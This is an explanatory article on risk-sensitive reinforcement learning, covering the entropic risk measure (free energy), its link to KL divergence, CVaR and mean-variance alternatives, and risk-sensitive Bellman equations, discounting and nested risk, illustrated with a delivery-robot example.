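# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with free-energy and KL-regularised objectives, and its use in safe control

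## What does a controller that maximises expected return ignore?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building controllers that improve by trial and error. The designer assigns a number, the reward, to each step of a task, and a learning algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Because the same behaviour can collect different amounts on different runs, the standard approach is to maximise the average over runs. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning scores behaviour by a quantity that also depends on how widely the results spread, usually with attention to how bad the bad runs are. According to Wang and Chapman's survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), the most common such quantity in work on autonomous systems is the free energy, or entropic risk measure, which is essentially the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

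### The standard problem

Most of the field works with Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when its battery is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

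A policy is a rule that gives the controller's probability of choosing each action in each state. For example, "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy.

The return is the total reward along one run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today, and after 17 steps it is worth 0.84. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the run stops at the next step. The return is random, so two robots with the same policy and the same starting battery charge can finish the day with different totals, for example if one battery runs flat.

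The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. It obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation averages over the policy's choice of action and the environment's response to it. The equation lets a planner calculate long-run values one step at a time. To find the best policy, the planner chooses the action that maximises the right-hand side in each state.

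All of that requires the transition probabilities. A controller that lacks them can learn V from experience, and the simplest rule for doing so is TD(0), short for one-step temporal-difference learning. After each step the algorithm nudges its estimate towards what it has just seen:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α is a small positive number, and the bracket is the TD error, the difference between the one-step target and the current estimate. In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Sutton and Barto illustrate the update with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes in a traffic jam, the commuter expects another 25, and can move the estimate for the whole drive towards 50 without waiting to get home.

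### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes to its destination, and returns are undiscounted. The safe route always gives a return of 8. The short route gives 10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot crashes and the return is −20. The short route's expected return is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, so a controller that maximises expected return takes it on every trip, for an average gain of 0.5 over the safe route.

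TD(0) reaches the same result from data. Suppose the current estimate for the short route is 8.5 and α is 0.1. A good trip has a TD error of +1.5 and raises the estimate to 8.65, while a crash has a TD error of −28.5 and lowers it to 5.65. Good trips outnumber crashes nineteen to one, and 19 × 1.5 = 28.5, so the updates cancel on average and the estimate fluctuates around the mean. The crashes affect the estimate, but the learner stores only one number per state, so it keeps no record of how the returns were distributed.

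A mean of 8.5 can conceal a rare but very large loss. For example, a third route that gives 10 on 999 trips in a thousand and −1,490 on the other one also has a mean of 8.5. A risk-neutral controller, meaning one that ranks options only by their mean, is indifferent between this route, the short route and a guaranteed 8.5.

If a crash is worse than −20, the designer can set a larger penalty. Any value below −30 brings the short route's mean return under 8, so the robot takes the safe route. This works well for a single known hazard and needs no new theory. It is harder when the harm depends on the whole run. Losing 20 points may be tolerable after earning 100 but ruinous after earning nothing, yet a reward that depends only on the current state and action must be the same in both cases. The designer can add a running total to the state, and Wang and Chapman describe methods that do this,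 but the larger problem usually takes more computation.

A controller can instead plan for the worst outcome, as control engineers have done for decades, with great success in aerospace. On the two routes, a worst-case controller compares −20 with 8 and takes the safe road. But it would do the same if the crash had a probability of one in a million. Wang and Chapman place risk-averse control between maximising expected return and planning for the worst case. They also point out that the probability of harm is not always the right thing to control. For example, a drainage system will overflow in a heavy enough storm whatever the valves do, and the operator wants the overflow to be small.

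### Measuring risk

The certainty equivalent of a random return is the fixed amount that a decision-maker values equally. For a risk-neutral controller, the certainty equivalent of the short route is its mean, 8.5. A risk-averse controller's certainty equivalent is below the mean, and a risk-seeking controller's is above it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, illustrate risk aversion with two lotteries. One pays 50 for certain, and the other pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both have a mean of 50, but most people take the certain 50.

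The classical certainty equivalent uses a utility function u, a rising curve that converts an amount into its worth to the recipient. Averaging the utility over the outcomes and converting back to the original units gives u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). When the curve flattens out at higher amounts, extra gains count for less than equal losses, and the result falls below the mean. With the arbitrary choice u(x) = √(x + 20), for example, the crash has utility 0, so the short route has an average utility of 0.95 × √30, or about 5.20, which converts back to a return of about 7.1. This is less than the safe route's return of 8, so this decision-maker takes the safe route. The free energy is computed the same way, with an exponential curve in place of the square root.

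Two other measures, both from finance, directly describe the bad end of the distribution. Financial texts state them in terms of losses. In terms of returns, value at risk at level α is the highest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most α. For the short route it is 10 at the 10% level and −20 at the 1% level. The 10% figure shows the measure's weakness, because it would still be 10 if the penalty for a crash were two million points.

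Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the worst tenth of trips on the short route, half are crashes and half are ordinary trips, so the CVaR at 10% is −5. At 5% it is −20, and at 100% it is the plain mean, 8.5. The two routes tie when α is 75%: a designer who judges by any smaller fraction than that should prefer the safe one. So even mild aversion to risk reverses the choice here, which is no surprise given that only half a point separates the means. (Free energies also give a lower bound on CVaR, the entropic value at risk or EVaR.)

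### Chance and ignorance

So far the 5% has been the chance of a random crash on each trip. Now suppose instead that the short route crosses a bridge that is either sound, in which case the robot always gets across, or rotten, in which case it always crashes, and the designer puts the probability of rot at 5%. For a single trip, the return is still 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, so every measure above gives the same figure as before. But over twenty trips, random and independent crashes give a probability of about 64% of at least one crash, and experience does not reduce the danger of the next trip. With the bridge, that probability is 5%, and the first trip shows whether the bridge is sound.

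An ordinary Markov decision process represents chance, but it takes the transition probabilities as given, so it cannot represent ignorance about them. The standard extension, which Murphy describes, treats whatever is unknown about them as a hidden, unchanging part of the state, and the controller updates its belief about it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. A controller that maximises expected return in this larger problem has a reason to gather information, but it still averages over what it doesn't know in the same way as it averages over chance outcomes.

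In practice, controllers often fail because the model omits a relevant fact altogether. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) trained a standard risk-neutral controller in simulation to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart. Its performance fell markedly when they tested it on poles with lengths between 0.2 and 0.8. A pole's length does not fluctuate during a run, so the failure is better explained by the change in the system since training than by bad luck.

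To say how far a true distribution Q departs from the assumed one, P, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/P(x)]

The divergence is zero when Q and P agree and grows as Q puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under P. Suppose the reference P is the short route's original odds, with a 5% probability of a crash. If the true probability is 10%, the divergence is about 0.02 (with natural logarithms). It rises to 0.83 if the true probability is 50%, and to 3.0 if a crash is certain. These values are finite because the model gives a crash a nonzero probability. If the model had given it zero probability, the divergence would be infinite for any true probability above zero. The measure is not symmetric, so it matters which distribution is the reference.

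### From operations research to AI safety

The idea that people judge gambles by something other than the mean goes back at least to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Howard and Matheson (1972) applied it to sequential decisions in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They replaced the expected total with a certainty equivalent under constant risk sensitivity, and gave one procedure for tasks of fixed length and another for tasks that run indefinitely. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat this as the founding paper and trace the field's name to it. Many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean the exponential criterion in particular.

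Control engineers reached the same idea at almost the same time. In 1973 David Jacobson replaced the average cost with the average of the exponential of the cost, and solved the resulting problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the standard model in control theory. He also connected the problem to a game in which an opponent picks the disturbances, an early sign that caution about chance might be related to protection against an adversary. In 1981 Peter Whittle extended the theory to controllers that have only noisy, partial measurements of the system.

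Wang and Chapman credit a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger with introducing several risk measures to machine learning. They date a version of Q-learning (a method that learns the values of actions from samples) for the exponential criterion to 2002. CVaR took its modern form at about the same time and has since become the main alternative to the exponential criterion. CVaR's parameter is easier to explain to a client because it is just a fraction of worst cases.

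In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), from DeepMind's safety analysis group, argue briefly for risk sensitivity as a safety measure. They expect a controller deployed outside the laboratory to meet unforeseen conditions, for reasons that include wrong assumptions, missing data, misspecified objectives, limited computation and deliberate attack. They argue that such perturbations can easily destabilise a risk-neutral policy, because it was trained to achieve a high mean return without regard to variance. They conclude that real-world deployment requires sensitivity to more than the mean.

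Nearly all the problems listed above are forms of ignorance, such as not knowing that a bridge is rotten or that a pole is the wrong length. Risk aversion does not directly address them, because the variance a controller can measure in training is only that of its training environment. If a robot has only ever driven over sound bridges, its returns will not vary, and a risk-averse objective will give it no reason to slow down. Delétang and colleagues address this by interpreting the strength of the risk aversion as a degree of distrust in the model itself. That interpretation depends on the mathematics of the free energy, particularly its link to the KL divergence.

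## How does the free energy put a value on a risky return?

The free energy is the certainty equivalent of a decision-maker with an exponential utility function. For a risk-averse controller, that function is u(x) = −exp(βx), where the risk parameter β is a negative number. The inverse of u is u⁻¹(y) = (1/β) log(−y). Putting both into the general recipe for a certainty equivalent, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), cancels the minus signs and leaves

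F(X; β) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

When β is positive, the utility u(x) = exp(βx) leads to the same formula, and the controller is risk-seeking. At β = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) sets the value there to the mean, which is also the formula's limit as β approaches 0.

### Why an exponential?

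Economists measure a utility function's risk aversion at a point x by −u″(x)/u′(x), its curvature relative to its slope. For the exponential, this ratio is −β at every x. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) notes in its review of utility theory that exponentials are the only functions with a constant positive ratio, apart from shifts and rescalings that don't change any choice.

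The square-root utility from the earlier example, √(x + 20), does not have a constant ratio. With it, the robot took the safe route. But if the robot already has 100 points, the short route is worth a total of about 108.4 and the safe one 108, so it takes the short route. With an exponential utility, the points it already has cannot change its choice, because adding a fixed amount c to every outcome adds exactly c to the free energy. This property is called translation invariance. According to *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017), essentially the only certainty equivalents that have it come from exponential or straight-line utilities, and a straight line gives the mean.

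Translation invariance lets a controller ignore the reward it has already collected, which makes planning much easier. It also means that, whatever the value of β, the free energy cannot treat the same loss as more serious after a bad run than after a good one.

### From the worst case to the best

Suppose the worst possible return is m, with probability p. When β is negative, exp(βX) is never larger than exp(βm), and its average is at least p exp(βm). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

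m ≤ F(X; β) ≤ m + log(1/p)/|β|

As β goes to −∞, the last term vanishes and the free energy falls to the worst case. By symmetry, it rises to the best case as β goes to +∞. Delétang and colleagues describe the curve between these limits as S-shaped, passing through the mean at β = 0.

The bound depends on the probability of the worst outcome only through its logarithm, so very unlikely events can affect the choices of a strongly risk-averse controller. Suppose the short route had a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. At β = −0.1, its free energy would be 9.9998, and the robot would take it. At β = −0.5, its free energy would be 7.10, and the robot would choose the safe route, as a worst-case planner would.

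For β near zero, a series expansion is more informative. The average of exp(βX) is 1 + βE[X] + (β²/2)E[X²] + …, and log(1 + z) is z − z²/2 + …. Combining the two and dividing by β gives

F(X; β) = E[X] + (β/2) Var[X] + (β²/6) E[(X − E[X])³] + …

A slightly risk-averse controller subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean return. The third term in the expansion of the free energy depends on the skewness of the return, and it lowers the value further when the long tail is on the side of low returns.

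If the return is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ², the series has no terms after the variance. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(βx) and completing the square gives another Gaussian density, centred on μ + βσ², times the constant exp(βμ + β²σ²/2). The new density integrates to 1, so the average of exp(βx) equals the constant. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the free energy, μ + (β/2)σ².

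### The short route

The short route returns 10 with 95% probability and −20 with 5% probability. At β = −0.1, the average of exp(βX) is 0.95 × e⁻¹ + 0.05 × e², or about 0.719. The logarithm of that is −0.330, and dividing by −0.1 gives a free energy of 3.30. The safe route always returns 8, so its free energy is 8 for every β. The robot takes the safe route because its free energy is higher.

The mean-variance formula gives a much higher value. With a variance of 42.75, it gives 8.5 − 0.05 × 42.75, or about 6.36. This would be exact for a Gaussian return with the same mean and variance, but such a return would fall to −20 or below less than once in 100,000 trips, whereas the robot crashes once in twenty. The variance is the same in both cases, but the exponential gives extra weight to the crashes, which are 5% of trips but contribute just over half of the 0.719. In the series, the third-order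 term subtracts another 1.92 and the fourth-order term 1.15, which brings the total to 3.29. Later terms make small corrections in both directions.

| β | Free energy of the short route | Mean plus (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.51 | 10.64 |
| 0 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| −0.01 | 8.27 | 8.29 |
| −0.1 | 3.30 | 6.36 |
| −0.5 | −14.01 | −2.19 |
| −2 | −18.50 | −34.25 |

The two columns agree well only when β is near zero. At β = 0.1 the approximation is higher than any return the robot can get, and at β = −2 it is lower than the value of a guaranteed crash. The free energy stays between −20 and 10. It equals the safe route's value of 8 when β is about −0.02, so even mild risk aversion changes the robot's choice.

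### Better outcomes, bigger stakes and mixed bets

If one policy does at least as well as another whatever happens, its free energy is at least as high. This property is called monotonicity, and the mean-variance formula violates it. Suppose a route gives 8 on most trips and 38 on one trip in twenty. It is never worse than the safe route, yet at β = −0.1 the mean-variance formula gives it only 7.36, because the formula penalises variance even when it comes from good luck. The route's free energy is 8.49.

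The free energy does not scale with the stakes. For any positive c,

F(cX; β) = c F(X; cβ)

so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by c. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot starts to count rewards in tens of points and leaves β at −0.1. The short route is now worth 0.827 and the safe route 0.8, so the robot switches to the short route, although nothing about the roads has changed. A β of −0.1 therefore means nothing until one knows the units of the reward. Marthe and colleagues point out that this is awkward in finance, where people convert between currencies, and less so in reinforcement learning, where designers usually normalise the rewards.

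The free energy is not positively homogeneous, so doubling a return does not necessarily double its value. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives a counterexample equivalent to a coin flip that pays 1 or nothing, with β = −1. The free energy of this flip is 0.38. Doubling the prize raises it to only 0.57, while positive homogeneity would require 0.76.

Positive homogeneity is arguably undesirable, because it makes a gamble that is acceptable at small stakes acceptable at any stakes. For example, the short route's CVaR at the 20% level is 2.5. If every reward were a thousand times larger, it would be 2,500, and the robot would still prefer the trip to staying at home for a return of zero. By contrast, the free energy at β = −0.1 falls from 3.30 to −10.50 when all the rewards double, so the robot would stay at home. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*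 (2024) proves that, under the entropic risk measure, any gamble that can lose becomes unacceptable at large enough stakes.

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) sets out these conditions for returns. Subadditivity means that the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. If risk is minus the free energy, positive homogeneity and subadditivity fail. Doubling the stakes on the short route amounts to holding two identical positions, and their joint value is −10.50, far below twice the single position's value of 3.30.

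A weaker condition, convexity, does hold for negative β. It says that a mixture of two positions is never riskier than the weighted average of their risks, so diversification never hurts. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) derives it from Hölder's inequality, which for a weight λ between 0 and 1 gives

E[exp(β(λX + (1 − λ)Y))] ≤ E[exp(βX)]^λ × E[exp(βY)]^(1−λ)

Taking logarithms and dividing by β, which is negative, reverses the inequality and gives the result. For example, if two robots on the short route each carry half of one load and their crashes are independent, the free energy of the delivery rises from 3.30 to 6.79.

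The free energies of independent returns add up, so twenty trips with independent crashes are worth 20 × 3.30, or 66. Suppose instead that the danger is a single bridge that is rotten with probability 5%, and that the robot must commit to all twenty trips in advance. Either every trip succeeds or every trip fails, so the free energy is −370, although the expected total is still 170. The free energy therefore penalises ignorance about the bridge heavily, provided that the designer's model includes the possibility of rot.

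### When the value is infinite

All the returns so far have had a worst case. If losses have no limit and β is negative, the average of exp(βX) may be infinite, which makes the free energy −∞. Whether this happens depends on how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. If it falls exponentially, as for an exponentially distributed loss with a mean of 5, the free energy is finite only while |β| is below 1/5. If the probability of losing more than x falls like 1/x³, the mean and variance are both finite, but the free energy is −∞ for every negative β. A controller cannot use the free energy to rank two policies that both have a value of −∞, so work on the measure usually excludes such cases by assumption, as *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) does. The free energy is always finite in tasks with bounded rewards and a fixed length.

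Control engineers encounter it even with Gaussian noise, because their standard cost is quadratic. Suppose that a disturbance w, with mean zero and variance σ², pushes a system off its target, and that the return is −(q/2)w². With a negative β, exp(βX) grows like exp(|β|qw²/2), while the Gaussian density shrinks like exp(−w²/(2σ²)). If |β|qσ² is less than 1, the density shrinks faster, the average is 1/√(1 − |β|qσ²), and the free energy is

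F = (1/(2|β|)) log(1 − |β|qσ²)

If |β|qσ² is 1 or more, the average is infinite.

With q and σ² both equal to 1, the mean return is −0.5. The free energy is −0.69 at β = −0.5, −1.28 at −0.9, −2.33 at −0.99 and −∞ at −1. The values just before β = −1 give little sign of this divergence, and the mean-variance formula does not show it at all, since it gives −0.75 at β = −1.

The free energy affects the controller's behaviour even before |β|qσ² reaches its limit of 1. If the controller leaves an error e on top of the disturbance w, the return is −(q/2)(e + w)², and the free energy penalises e² by 1/(1 − |β|qσ²) times as much as the risk-neutral objective does. With qσ² = 1 and β = −0.9, that factor is ten, so the controller uses much more effort to remove the error. Beyond the limit, the free energy is not finite for any e.

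Peter Whittle called this neurotic breakdown. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) defines it as a problem that has a finite optimal cost at one level of risk aversion and an infinite one at a higher level. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (Roulet, Fazel and colleagues, 2019) gives the condition for linear systems with many variables and time steps, where q is replaced by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how strongly the disturbances raise the cost. It also restates the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the disturbance. In one dimension, the opponent gains qw²/2 and incurs a penalty of w²/(2|β|σ²). Once |β|qσ² exceeds 1, the opponent's net gain grows without limit as the size of w increases.

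*Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) reports the same excessive caution in experiments that compare the exponential controller with one that limits risk through an explicit constraint. The two behave similarly at low risk aversion, but near breakdown the exponential controller becomes very conservative. In one comparison at similar state penalties, the constrained controller needed less control effort.

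*State-Output Risk-Constrained Quadratic Control of Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2022) reports a different weakness. Its test system has occasional large voltage shocks, which make the noise skewed. The exponential controller did better than a risk-neutral one but remained vulnerable to the shocks, and its risk aversion could not be increased further without breakdown. The free energy depends on skew, as the short route shows, but the standard controller computes it for Gaussian noise with the same variance. The calculation therefore omits the skew, which is the shocks' most dangerous feature.

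### Compared with mean-variance and CVaR

A mean-variance objective needs only the mean and variance, stays finite whenever the variance does, and has a parameter that is easy to explain as the amount of average return to give up for each unit of variance. Designers sometimes use the free energy as a convenient substitute. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, tested this substitution on a simulated thermostat with skewed temperature disturbances, using ten million runs per setting. When the room started at 20 °C or just below, a more negative β reduced the variance of the total cost and raised its mean, as the mean-variance approximation predicts. When it started at 20.5 °C or above, this trade-off appeared only for β between about −1.25 and 0, and was too small to matter. Making β more negative below about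 −1.25 increased both the mean cost and its variance, so a designer who does this to get steadier behaviour can get a controller that is less steady and worse on average.

CVaR has no such link to the variance. It is finite whenever the mean is, and it scales with the units of reward. Its blind spot is how losses are distributed inside the worst fraction that it averages. The third route from the earlier example, with its one-in-a-thousand return of −1,490, shows the difference:

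| Route | Free energy, β = −0.1 | CVaR, worst 5% | Mean plus (β/2) × variance, β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Short | 3.30 | −20 | 6.36 |
| Third | −1,421 | −20 | −104 |

CVaR at 5% or any larger fraction gives the short route and the third route the same value, whereas their free energies differ by more than 1,400 points. The free energy now depends almost entirely on the figures of −1,490 and one in a thousand, so whether this difference is an advantage depends on how much the designer trusts them.

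Smith and Chapman prefer CVaR for managing stormwater, where regulations already refer to the worst 10% or 1% of storms, and consider the exponential criterion better suited to subjective goals such as indoor comfort. But CVaR is harder to compute. For a model with just two water tanks and one pump, their free-energy planner finished in 10 minutes, while their CVaR planner took 136 hours because it had to track the running cost as an extra part of the state.

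## Can free energy be optimised one step at a time?

The Bellman equation makes planning practical by replacing a search over whole policies with a choice of action in each state. A robot with two options on each of twenty trips has about a million fixed plans to compare, but with the equation it needs only twenty comparisons. Free energy can be optimised in the same way if later rewards count in full. Discounting those rewards complicates the method, and researchers disagree about the best remedy.

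### The risk-sensitive Bellman equation

Consider a task of fixed length without discounting. The return from the present step onwards is G = r + G′, where r is the next reward and G′ is the total of all the rewards after it. The value of a state s under a given policy is now the free energy of G instead of its mean:

V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(βG) equals exp(βr) exp(βG′). If the next state is s′, the average of exp(βG′) over everything that can happen afterwards is exp(βV(s′)), by the definition of V. (This uses the Markov property.) Averaging over the next states as well gives

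E[exp(βG)] = E[exp(βr) exp(βV(s′))]

Taking logarithms and dividing by β produces the risk-sensitive Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + V(s′)))]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a free energy in place of the mean. It becomes simpler in terms of the exponential value function, Z(s) = exp(βV(s)):

Z(s) = E[exp(βr) Z(s′)]

At the end of a run, no reward remains, so V = 0 and Z = 1. The equation for Z is an ordinary expectation, except that each reward multiplies the next state's value instead of adding to it.

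When β is negative, a high V means a low Z, so the best action is the one with the smallest Z:

Z(s) = min over actions of E[exp(βr) Z(s′)]

This step-by-step choice is optimal for the whole run. The factors exp(βr) are positive, so a lower Z in any later state can never raise Z in the current state. Translation invariance means that reward the robot has already collected doesn't affect the choice. Randomising doesn't help, because choosing randomly between two actions only averages their Z values.

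### A two-step example

Suppose the delivery robot has β = −0.1 and starts at a warehouse, where it can take the ring road or an alley. The ring road gives no reward and always leads to a depot. The alley gives a reward of 3 and leads to the depot with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the robot gets stuck in the alley and has to be towed, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the run. From the depot, the robot chooses between the short route and the safe one, which gives a reward of 8.

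The calculation starts at the end. At the depot, the safe route has Z = exp(−0.8), or 0.449, and the short route has Z = 0.719, as found earlier. The robot would take the safe route, so Z at the depot is 0.449. In the alley, Z is exp(1), or 2.718, if the robot is stuck.

At the warehouse, the ring road has Z = 0.449, the same as the depot. For the alley, Z is exp(−0.3) × (0.9 × 0.449 + 0.1 × 2.718), or about 0.501. The ring road has the smaller Z, so the robot takes the ring road and then the safe route, with a free energy of 8. Computing the free energy of each complete plan directly gives the same winner:

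| Plan | Mean return | Free energy, β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road, safe route | 8 | 8 |
| Ring road, short route | 8.5 | 3.30 |
| Alley, safe route | 9.2 | 6.91 |
| Alley, short route | 9.65 | 3.85 |

A risk-neutral robot would make the opposite choice at both steps, taking the alley and then the short route. The planner has to work backwards because the better start depends on which route the robot will take later. In the table, the alley would be the better start if the robot were going to take the short route.

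### Why other measures fail

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, trace Bellman equations to three conditions. The probabilities of what happens next must depend on the past only through a summary of it, such as the current state. The return must build up step by step, as a sum does. The measure that turns a random return into a single value must be compatible with both of these conditions.

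To be compatible with step-by-step optimisation, a risk measure must meet two conditions. First, valuing each next state separately and then valuing the gamble over those values must give the same result as valuing the whole return at once. Second, it must be possible to move a reward that is already certain outside the measure. When the return is an ordinary sum of rewards, this second condition is translation invariance.

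| Measure | Staged evaluation works | Certain rewards come out |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy, including the mean | Yes | Yes |
| Certainty equivalent with square-root utility | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Not in general | Yes |

*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proved that only the entropic family passes both tests. The theorem covers measures that depend only on the probabilities of the possible returns, never decrease when returns improve, and count any possible loss as a risk. The family includes the mean, at β = 0, and the worst case, at β = −∞. It excludes the best case because that measure ignores any loss that might not happen.

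Kupper and Schachermayer's proof begins with a coin flip for very small stakes. The value that a measure gives to this bet determines β. A random walk made of such flips, stopped at suitable moments, can approximate any bounded return, and staged evaluation carries the same β to that return. So a designer who accepts the theorem's conditions has only β left to choose. Without translation invariance, they found that essentially any certainty equivalent with an increasing, continuous utility function remains possible. The square-root robot, for example, can evaluate in stages, but it must also keep track of how many points it has.

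In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) asked which measures a planner can maximise exactly by picking the best action in each state, even if it stores the whole distribution of returns for every state. For undiscounted tasks of fixed length, and measures that vary continuously with the distribution, they proved that only the free energy and the mean qualify, apart from measures that rank returns in the same order as one of these. The restriction applies to finding the best policy; for a fixed policy, a planner can also compute the variance and higher moments recursively.

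This result matters for distributional reinforcement learning, a popular approach that learns the distribution of returns instead of just its mean. According to Marthe and colleagues, the extra information does not let a planner optimise CVaR or a quantile in the usual way, one step at a time, although learning the distribution can still make training more stable.

### CVaR and the running total

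A static risk objective applies the risk measure once, to the whole return. Suppose the robot first collects either 0 or 40, with equal probability, and then chooses between the short and the safe route, and the designer wants to maximise static CVaR at the 60% level.

The worst 60% of runs consist of all the runs that began with 0, which are half of all runs, and the worst fifth of those that began with 40. When the robot starts with 0, every outcome enters the average, so only the mean matters and the robot should take the short route. When it starts with 40, only the worst fifth of outcomes matters. The total in that fifth would average 42.5 on the short route and 48 on the safe route, so the robot should take the safe route.

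This plan has a CVaR of 15.08, compared with 14.67 for always taking the safe route and 14.17 for always taking the short route. To act optimally, the robot therefore has to keep track of its first reward, although that reward has no effect on the roads. If it recalculated the CVaR at 60% for the remaining trip alone, it would take the safe route after either first reward, departing from the optimal plan. The optimal plan also takes the short route after a bad start and the safe route after a good one, while a designer who worries about ruin would probably want the reverse.

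A planner can handle this by adding the running total to the state, which is correct but slow, as Smith and Chapman found with their water tanks. Many researchers have used a faster method that tracks a changing risk level between 0 and 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can fail to find the best policy, however finely the planner divides up the risk levels. It correctly evaluates a fixed policy, but when it optimises, it can report a CVaR higher than any policy achieves, and overestimating is the worse error for a safety measure. Hau and colleagues list motion planning for automated vehicles among the affected applications.

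### What discounting breaks

With a discount factor γ, the return from step t onwards enters the total multiplied by γᵗ. The scaling rule from the previous section, F(cX; β) = c F(X; cβ), then gives

F(γᵗG; β) = γᵗ F(G; βγᵗ)

So at step t the controller behaves as if its risk parameter were βγᵗ. The Bellman equation survives, but with a different parameter at every step:

Vₜ(s) = max over actions of F(r + γVₜ₊₁(s′); βγᵗ)

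Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) built a planner on value functions of this kind in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*. In Rosas and colleagues' terms, a discounted return builds up step by step only if the state includes the running discount γᵗ, which amounts to a clock. When the objective is the mean, γᵗ multiplies every option equally and so doesn't affect the choice, but when it is the free energy, γᵗ also changes the attitude to risk.

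As a result, the optimal policy is generally not stationary, meaning that the best action depends on the time as well as the state. Suppose the robot chooses between the short and the safe route every day, with β = −0.1 and γ = 0.9. It prefers the short route once its risk parameter is closer to zero than about −0.02. It therefore takes the safe route on the first sixteen trips and the short route after that, even though a crash remains just as likely and just as damaging.

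Whether this is a flaw depends on what the discount represents. If a point next month is worth less than a point today, a future crash is a smaller loss, and the free energy is almost risk-neutral for small gambles. But designers often discount only to keep an infinite sum finite, and then the fading caution is an unintended side effect. A robot that planned afresh on the seventeenth day, with β reset to −0.1, would return to the safe route.

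The fading does make long tasks easier to solve. In *RASR*, the 2022 preprint of the same work by Hau, Petrik and colleagues, the planner uses the time-dependent equation for T steps and follows the risk-neutral policy from then on. The loss is at most proportional to γ²ᵀ. One factor of γᵀ comes from the shrinking weight of later rewards, and the other from the shrinking gap between the free energy and the mean. If the planner used an arbitrary policy after T steps, the loss would shrink only like γᵀ, and the same accuracy would require about twice the planning horizon.

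### Nested risk

A designer who wants the robot to stay equally cautious can apply the free energy again at every step, always with the same β:

V(s) = max over actions of [r + γF(V(s′); β)]

This is nested risk, which is identical to static risk when γ = 1 because the free energy can be evaluated in stages. When γ is below 1 the two differ, and under nested risk the robot takes the safe route every day.

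Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, prove that a stationary policy is optimal under this objective and that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the optimal value. If two estimates of the value function differ by at most d in every state, their free energies also differ by at most d, because free energy is monotone and translation invariant. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd, which is why the updates converge. With γ = 0.9, each round of updates removes at least a tenth of the largest remaining error.

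With nested free energy, the number that the robot maximises no longer has a clear meaning for the designer. Suppose a robot takes the short route and gets the payment two steps later, with γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1. The static free energy of the discounted payment is 3.93. The nested value is 2.67 if the robot learns about a crash only when the payment is due, and 3.36 if it learns one step earlier, even though it cannot act on the information. The return has the same distribution in both cases. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem therefore does not apply to nested risk, because it concerns measures that depend only on that distribution.

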